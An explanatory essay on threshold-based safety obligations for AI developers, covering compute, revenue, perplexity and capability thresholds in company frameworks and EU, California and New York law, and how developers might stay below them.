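# Threshold-based safety obligations for AI developers and the incentive to stay below them

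## What a threshold obligation is and who faces one

A threshold obligation is a duty that applies only once a measured quantity passes a stated level. Tax and labour law contain many of them. In artificial intelligence, the quantity is usually the computation used to train a model, the revenue of the company that built it, or the model's performance on tests of dangerous skills. The duties range from publishing a safety plan to protecting the model from theft. AI companies have written such thresholds into their own policies since 2023, and the European Union and three American states have put them into law. Because complying takes time and money, each threshold also gives developers a reason to stay below it.

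In May 2025 Anthropic released two Claude models with different levels of protection. Claude Sonnet 4 had the company's ordinary protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while the more capable Claude Opus 4 had a stricter set, ASL-3. The evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) included an experiment in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. All the groups had basic internet resources, and all but the control group also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average score of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported this as an "uplift" of 1.70 times for Sonnet and 2.53 times for Opus. The company had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

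Both models' uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged Opus 4 too close to that figure to rule the danger out. The margins of error support this judgment. If the control group's average is taken as exact, 2.8 times uplift corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the margin for Opus 4 (63%, plus or minus 13 points) and well outside the margin for Sonnet 4 (42%, plus or minus 11). Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models separately, also reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the weapons pathway. The evidence on Sonnet 4 is limited because the trial used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was likely less capable than the final one.

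ASL-3 required much stronger safeguards than ASL-2. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and defended its weights (its numerical parameters) against opportunistic theft. For ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company added classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, wider monitoring for attempts to break the safeguards, and more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions from legitimate users. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold even slightly has to adopt all the added safeguards at once. Economists call the resulting jump in costs a notch.

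The two product tiers did not stay separate. Anthropic reports on its transparency pages that it deployed the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5. As models improve, the cheaper ones also reach a fixed capability threshold, so a developer that stays below it for years has either held back its models or found another way to avoid the threshold.

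### The basic terms

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, such as the weapons-planning trial above. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold. A model that misses the performance target counts as safe at that level. Rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, are harder to run because they typically need human participants. *Safeguards* are the security, monitoring and access measures that a developer must have in place above a threshold. A *frontier safety framework* is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them.

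These frameworks can base their thresholds on different quantities. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of the most advanced models, distinguishes three types in its 2025 brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. These are compute thresholds, risk thresholds, which cap the estimated probability and size of a harm, and capability thresholds, which name something a model can do. Aviation regulators can use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have decades of failure data. AI developers have very little, so they usually use capability thresholds as a compromise. A model crosses a fourth type, the outcome threshold, if it would uniquely enable a scenario leading to a specified intolerable event.

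### From company policies to statutes

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first one to September of that year. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of them had published one. METR found capability thresholds in all of these policies except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

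According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4 was one of several models that developers released with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making weapons. The report adds that most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it legally required.

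Governments began defining these models at about the same time as the companies did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares with later attempts. The European Union's AI Act followed and set a compute threshold at a tenth of the level that California and New York later chose, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining frontier model*. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach better grounded in evidence. After an expert working group reported, the legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 without the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Those parts included a required shutdown capability and duties that applied before training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

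California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. Tam describes federal policy as still largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills before Congress and none passed.

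### Who is covered, and what a covered model needs

These rules use two kinds of threshold. A *scope threshold* determines whether a rule covers a developer or model, and a *trigger threshold* determines which safeguards a covered model needs. California's statute sets a scope threshold but delegates the setting of trigger thresholds.

SB 53 sets its scope by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold of $500 million a year for the heaviest duties, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports. Large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, which the law leaves them to set. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way but constrains the drafting more. In the text that METR quotes, signatories must define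 measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Either kind of threshold can have more than one level. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a basic transparency report for a new model and report safety incidents. Only developers also above the revenue threshold must maintain a public framework, register with the state and submit recurring summaries of the risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's framework, which uses trigger thresholds, has a "High" level that requires safeguards before a model's release and a "Critical" level that also requires them during development. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model, GPT-6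 Astra, and in September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the added restrictions included stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training.

The distinction matters for avoidance because different people control the two kinds of threshold. Only the legislature can change a scope threshold in a statute. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer and instead gave the state's Department of Technology the job of sending the Legislature an annual report with recommendations. Whether a developer is covered depends on facts recorded in its training logs and accounts. With a trigger threshold, the developer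 usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached it. For Opus 4, one internal team at Anthropic wrote the capability report, another criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. A developer below the scope threshold has no duty under SB 53 to write a framework, and so no duty to set trigger thresholds.

### Three ways to end up below a line

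A developer may stay below a threshold through *real restraint*, such as training a smaller model, removing hazardous material from the training data, or choosing not to build a capability. This may be the rule's purpose. If a company makes sure that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon, the public has little need for the classifiers and security controls that the rule would require for a model that could.

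Restraint is harder to recognise when a threshold measures something other than danger, such as compute. The Frontier Model Forum warns that better algorithms may let developers create high-risk systems with less compute than people had believed necessary. A company that benefits from this may report its compute honestly, stay below the threshold, and still produce a model as dangerous as one above it. If it does, the rule has failed because compute was a poor measure of the danger, not because the company evaded the rule.

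*Reclassification* means changing a model's label, the interpretation of the rule, or the rule itself without changing the model. Opus 4 shows how much room for interpretation a developer can have. Anthropic could have noted that the result of 2.53 was below its own 2.8 figure and treated it as weaker evidence in favour of the stricter standard. It chose the cautious reading, but reserved the option of removing or adjusting the ASL-3 protections if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Such a downgrade would be an ordinary correction if new tests supported it, and reclassification if only the company's view of the cost had changed. An outsider who sees only the new label cannot tell which of these happened.

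*Reorganised development* means changing how the work is arranged, for example by dividing it among affiliated companies, training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or moving a project to another jurisdiction. Legislators have anticipated some of these arrangements. California and New York both add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, and New York's compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company headquartered elsewhere can still be subject to New York's law. The state's original RAISE Act also covered distilled models, but amendments of March 2026 removed that coverage, as the Center for Data Innovation reports.

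All three look the same in a regulator's files, which show a model or a company below the threshold. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the model's abilities, the description, or the arrangement of the work changed. A cluster of models or companies just under a threshold, which economists call bunching, is therefore a reason to look closer but proves little on its own.

### Why rule-makers use lines at all

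A legislature could avoid the problem by imposing the same duties on every developer or by judging each one individually. Uniform duties would fall hardest on small firms, because much of the cost of a safety framework, a testing programme and a hundred security controls is the same whatever the size of the company. A start-up training modest models would pay that cost for little gain in safety. In an October account of SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the thresholds as a way to reach the largest developers and the models most likely to cause catastrophe while keeping the burden off smaller companies.

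Case-by-case judgments would be less predictable than thresholds. A developer can estimate its compute and look up its revenue before a project begins, then plan for the duties that will follow. California's criteria for revising its thresholds reflect this concern. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they include how well a person can determine whether they are covered, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that decisions inside companies also become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance, and that some safeguards need long preparation. Its members have an interest in presenting their frameworks as orderly, but the point about preparation is hard to dispute. Anthropic gave the same reason for applying ASL-3 before it was sure that Opus 4 required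 it.

Checking a compute figure also takes far less work than running a two-day trial with human participants and expert graders, so a regulator can use compute to select a few models for more demanding scrutiny. The Forum regards compute as at best an initial filter of this sort.

Where to set the threshold, and what it should measure, remain disputed. The Center for Data Innovation says a broad threshold burdens relatively benign models and a narrow one lets risky models through. In comments on California's draft expert report, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) preferred compute, combined with other metrics, to thresholds based on the developer, because compute best met its test of a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with risk. It also wanted any threshold to be easy to update. A June paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead proposed looking at the organisation,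 for example at its annual spending on AI research or compute. Anthropic's proposal for federal rules combines the approaches. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover developers that have very large models and either high AI revenue or high research spending. Australia, which announced mandatory frontier rules on 10 November 2026, had yet to specify any threshold, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). California has already put its figures into law, but Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the regime for years.

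## Thresholds set by training compute, revenue or prediction error

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, from two numbers it has to choose anyway: how many parameters the model will have and how much text it will train on. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the hardware performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the approximation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

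C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. This is 4% below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training it on one trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

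The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak achieved in practice. One of the Commission's examples assumes H100 chips running at 50% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the 9.6 × 10^24 run in about 22 and a half days. At 55%, the same chips would have crossed the threshold in the same time. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the share of peak speed achieved, could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

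Providers may use either method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9.6 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.25 × 10^25. With any good-faith estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold of 10^25, the true figure could be above the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions so that it can check them.

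The EU count is cumulative, covering the original training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. In the example above, fine-tuning that added 5% would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^25. The count excludes some work, such as failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

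### The European Union's presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated text). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but this presumption does not settle the model's status by itself. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose and so falls under the Act's lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

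The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate compute before a large run, the Commission's guidelines tell them to estimate the total before starting. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission at that point. If it is lower, the provider must keep tracking compute use throughout the model's life, because later training can still take the model over the threshold.

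When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk and needs them. The provider has a better chance if it argues that the model is not very capable by current standards. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission reads this as a standard that rises over time. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

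The EU therefore combines a fixed figure for notification with a moving standard for classification. As the largest training runs grow, a provider with a model just above 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of leaving the category. This weakens the incentive to stay just below the threshold, but only somewhat, because the provider must make a case for leaving and comply in the meantime.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from when the model met the condition. The Commission has had its enforcement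 powers over these providers since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company could therefore use about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to improve such a model before it became a provider. If the original developer did the same work, all of that compute would count towards the developer's total.

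### The state laws

California set its compute threshold ten times higher. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. Including integer operations keeps developers from arguing that some low-precision arithmetic falls outside the count. Compute alone determines whether a foundation model qualifies, because the law provides no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless and no power to designate a dangerous model below it.

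The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have a frontier model. A developer counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much compute.

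A frontier developer whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which the statute defines as any person controlling the developer, controlled by it or under common control with it. A company therefore cannot avoid this duty by placing its model in a subsidiary with no sales. The affiliates rule applies only to revenue, and the definition of a frontier model does not combine the compute that affiliated companies use on separate models.

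Earlier versions of SB 53 set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The final figure is thus partly a political compromise, and no one derived it from an estimate of which companies are dangerous.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to JD Supra. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The current law uses the same 10^26 threshold as California, and the law firm Davis Polk confirms that later training and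 fine-tuning count towards it. For the heavier duties, New York replaced compute spending with revenue above $500 million, a test that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls identical to California's.

Under the original test, a start-up that had spent several hundred million dollars on training would have been a large developer even if it had sold nothing. Now it has only the lighter duties until its revenue, or that of its affiliates, passes $500 million. A large retailer or bank that trained one frontier model, however, would immediately be a large developer, because the new test counts gross revenue from every line of business.

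A developer has to check how Illinois's SB 315 defines compute, revenue and affiliates before assuming that one calculation will work for all three states, because these comparisons with California do not establish the Illinois statute's scope.

Revenue is a practical second test because a company knows last year's figure before it begins a project, and a regulator can check it against the accounts. But revenue measures the ability to bear a regulatory burden and has little to do with danger. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

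### How many models a fixed line catches

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many. They projected that the world's total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when developers put most of it into models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

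| Threshold | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

The figures are median forecasts of the cumulative number of released models. When Kumar and Manning applied the method to the years 2020–2023, the true counts fell within their intervals every time. However, they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some of the intervals were wide, which makes this result weaker evidence for the method.

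The forecast also differs from the number of regulated models because it includes, for example, models that developers release only in China, and leaves out modified versions. The underlying database lists only notable models, which biases the medians downwards. Because one company may release many models, the number of regulated companies will grow more slowly than the number of models in the table. In California and New York, the revenue test further reduces the number of companies that have the heavier duties.

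A company competing to build the most capable model cannot stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for long without giving up that aim. Staying below is more realistic for developers whose models reach the threshold a few years later, because they could stop at 90% of it without losing much. As the most capable models use more compute, a fixed threshold therefore gives a reason to limit training to companies that the legislature may never have had in mind.

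Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier. For instance, a regulator could cover any model trained in the next three months that came within a factor of ten of the largest existing one. The median forecast is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a dangerous model would no longer be covered once competitors had trained much larger ones, even though it remained just as dangerous. A fixed threshold therefore makes more sense than a moving one if risk depends on what a model can do rather than on being ahead of everyone else.

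### The case for and against compute

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they serve as an initial filter, sparing small firms the cost of testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that regulators should base restrictions only on the tests that follow. It adds that other filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when some of the harm may already have happened.

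The essay also argues that companies probably wouldn't hide their compute, because a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars and few firms would spend that much on a project that depended on lying to a government. This argument is persuasive about outright concealment, but it applies less to a company that reports truthfully after choosing a favourable estimation method or arranging its work so that less of it counts.

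Efficiency gains are a harder problem. If training a model to some level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations and researchers cut that by two-thirds, the next model with that ability needs only 6.7 × 10^25 and falls outside California's law. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the EU's threshold months after the Act became law.

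Reasoning at run time creates a different gap. Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models can often do better with more time. The laws count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that teaches this skill, but not the compute used each time someone runs the model, so its performance can rise while its recorded training compute stays the same. Transformer suggests counting run-time compute as well, or covering any model whose abilities match those of models above the line, as some drafts of SB 1047 did. It calls the second idea "a bit of a fudge". Both would also give up some of the main advantage of training compute, because a developer cannot know before training how much run-time compute its users will use, and cannot compare abilities until it has a model to test.

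The growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the threshold, but improving efficiency is a reason to lower it. Transformer mentions this conflict in a note and does not resolve it. Leaving it unresolved was easier in 2024, when the essay could describe serious help with biological weapons as a risk that had not yet appeared and would appear first in the largest models. Developers have since released several models for which they could not rule out such help. The pressing question now is when smaller models will acquire the same abilities, and compute is least useful for answering that question.

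Rule-makers can respond by revising the figure, some more easily than others. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. The Commission can do this by delegated act, without a new law. The official text still gave 10^25 in July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to prepare to replace the metric as well as the number.

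### OpenAI's proposal to use prediction error

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a different metric. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. They can then measure how well it predicts text that it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average error:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

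N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would score 0, so lower scores are better.

Pachocki published prediction-error scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, compared with 40% for 0.91 and 45% for 0.8. Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7 but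 does not know what they will be.

He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advance he would consider sufficient is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. In a separate company statement, OpenAI says that the conditions for crossing the first limit should focus on how well developers can monitor their models. It adds that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, and cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September. Neither document specifies a figure for the first limit or who would enforce it.

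One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, whereas compute may stay the same or fall. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development for this reason.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is unpredictable, and near that score small improvements may reflect large gains in ability. Developers use different test data. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable but does not improve its perplexity.

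As thezvi points out, the published graph of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity might have let all of it through. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now. But a developer could still avoid crossing a perplexity limit by stopping pre-training just short of it and putting its effort into reinforcement learning.

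Comparing companies' scores is also difficult. OpenAI's scores come from predicting its own internal code, which outsiders do not have. Companies also use different tokenisers, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokens average four bytes of text and another's average five. If the first scores 0.8 per token and the second 1.0, they predict the text equally well, because each has an error of 0.2 per byte. Microsoft avoided both problems when it reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and already used the same tokeniser. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that companies may need to report errors per byte, on new shared test data.

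Developers usually want their models to score well, and testers worry that a model has seen the answers. Under a binding perplexity limit, a developer near the limit would instead prefer a worse score. It could get one by choosing less predictable test text or by leaving some relevant material out of the training data. An outside body would therefore need to choose the test set and run the test on the model.

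### Comparing the quantities

The table uses two of California's criteria for revising its thresholds, advance knowledge and outside verification. It adds two more, the link to risk and resistance to manipulation. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Quantity | Link to risk | Knowable in advance | Verifiable by outsiders | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, fixed line | Moderate: larger models tend to be more capable, but efficiency and run-time reasoning weaken the link | Strong: developers plan compute before a run, though later training can add to it | Moderate: a regulator needs the training logs, and estimates may be 30% out | Moderate: outright concealment is risky, but the counting rules leave choices |
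| Training compute relative to the largest model | Moderate: follows the frontier but drops older models that are still dangerous | Moderate: depends on competitors' models and may change every few months | Weak: requires reliable figures for competitors as well | Moderate: same choices as for a fixed line |
| Annual revenue, including affiliates | Weak: measures ability to pay for compliance | Strong: uses the previous year's figure | Strong: a regulator can check the accounts | Strong: the affiliates rule blocks the simplest method |
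| Log-perplexity | Moderate: reflects gains in pre-training but misses gains from reasoning | Moderate: developers can forecast it from smaller runs but must train the model to be sure | Weak: needs access to the model and a shared test set | Weak: depends on the test data and tokeniser, and developers can shift effort to later training |

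## Thresholds set by what a model can do

A developer cannot avoid a capability threshold by reaching the same ability with less compute. But a training log does not show what a model can do, so the developer has to interpret the threshold's wording and decide whether its model meets it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all publish such frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but in a May 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) described it as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

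### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and there are perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide.

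Google DeepMind's main threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level for harm that would be "significant but not severe". OpenAI also tracks biological risk, using levels called High and Critical.

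All such definitions need a baseline against which to compare the help a model gives. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each new model with the previous one could find a small increase every time, even as the total increase grew large.

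### Cyberattacks

The three companies differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed the risk but left the threshold undecided, and that the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyberattack skills, but no result commits it to adding safeguards.

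Google DeepMind bases its threshold on the harm that could result, while OpenAI bases its thresholds on what the model can do. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

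Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level roughly equivalent in the harm they describe, but a model could meet one and not the other. Suppose a model can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, but defenders use the same model to fix most of the flaws first. The model would meet OpenAI's definition because it can automate such attacks, but Google DeepMind could conclude that the expected increase in harm was not severe in scale.

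*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, points out that AI may greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. A definition based on harm would cover that stage, which a definition based on automation could miss.

### Automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner, so the companies also set thresholds for it. Google DeepMind has two levels, "acceleration" and "automation". A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

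Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere and the overall rate of progress stays constant, the second condition is not met.

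Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". The threshold would therefore be an 81-fold (9 × 9) effective scaleup in one year.

Setting the threshold at exactly two did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August 2026 the company put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to unpublished data, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In the illustration above, that would give about a 76-fold scaleup instead of an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though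 it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that they had not crossed it. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the company had. METR's wider study estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but its range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. Estimates that uncertain cannot establish whether a developer near the threshold has crossed it.

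On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that model to be below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can assess either a single model or its whole research programme.

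Counting expectations is reasonable because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is already finished. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Zinner notes that Anthropic kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

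### What a developer must do after crossing

The table summarises the consequences. The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google DeepMind's "2+" is RAND's Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

| Threshold | Before release | During development or internal use |
|---|---|---|
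| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | ASL-3 security for the weights |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | At least the same security |
| Anthropic, automated research | Better internal testing of safeguards | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and published reports |
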